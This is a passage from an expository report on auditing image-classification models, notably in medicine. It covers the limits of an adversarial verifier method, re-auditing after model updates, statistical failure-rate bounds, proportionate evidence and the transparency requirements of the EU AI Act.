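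Suppose the measured completeness error is 5 per cent, the measured soundness error is 1 per cent, and the classes are equal in size. The theorem then guarantees a precision of at least 94 per cent if r is 1, but only 78 per cent if r is 20. In general, nobody can estimate r from data. Turan and colleagues do not calculate the guarantee for their experiments and treat the theorem as a motivation for the method.

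The measured soundness also applies only to the trained Morgana. A better adversary might find misleading selections that this one missed. The contest doesn't include the tool that produces the concept values, so if the value for "grass" also contains other information, it still counts as a value for grass under the theorem.

The method also does not rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut does predict the class in the training data. Turan and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When every training picture followed the shortcut, the verifier was 94.2 per cent accurate on clean pictures, no better than an ordinary concept bottleneck model with a nonlinear final stage (95.0 per cent). The contest helped once the training data contained some counterexamples. With 1 per cent clean pictures, the verifier reached 97.1 per cent and the bottleneck model 94.8 per cent.

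A developer could use this method to build a model that is easier to check. An auditor can't use it on a model that a hospital already has, because it trains a new classifier instead of explaining the existing one.

### After the model changes

An audit applies to one version of a model and the software around it. Small changes to either can matter. For example, better image resizing made the manufacturing-defect detector less reliable. An audit's conclusions should therefore lapse when the conditions they depend on change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For a medical model, those conditions include the weights, how the images are prepared, and which hospitals and scanners supply them.

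An auditor can update some of the evidence for a new version of a model without repeating the expert work. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 tests that required a radiologist to judge each answer, so its failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. The auditor can run both versions on 3,000 fresh inputs from the same range and compare their decisions automatically. If all the decisions match, the versions disagree on at most about 0.1 per cent of such inputs, and the new version's failure rate is at most about 0.2 per cent. Each 0.1 per cent limit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent.

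This shortcut doesn't work for findings about the model's internals. Two versions of a model can give the same output for every input and still represent the patient's sex differently. A concept direction from the old version may stand for something else in the new one, so the auditor has to find the concepts again and repeat the tests of coverage and use.

### When weaker evidence is enough

Many uses don't justify all this work. If an app sorts holiday photographs into albums, its users will notice most mistakes and can correct them. An engineer who uses explanations to look for bugs will test each suspicion anyway, so a false lead wastes some time, and a missed bug leaves the engineer no worse off than before. On this view, the amount of evidence required should depend on how much harm a wrong verdict could do, how easily someone could reverse that harm, and whether anyone would notice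 it.

The view is sound for claims that a model does something, which one good demonstration can establish. It is riskier for claims that a model doesn't do something, because people reuse models and faults can pass from one to the next, as they did from PubMedCLIP to the COVID-19 classifier built on it. A developer who skips most of the requirements for a low-stakes product should still state the claim, the version and the range of inputs. This takes almost no effort, and the next user can then see what nobody has checked.

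The EU AI Act also sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output. It doesn't specify how much of a model's reasoning an explanation must cover, or require proof that the model uses the concepts the explanation names. A hospital that wants evidence of either should ask for it in the contract.
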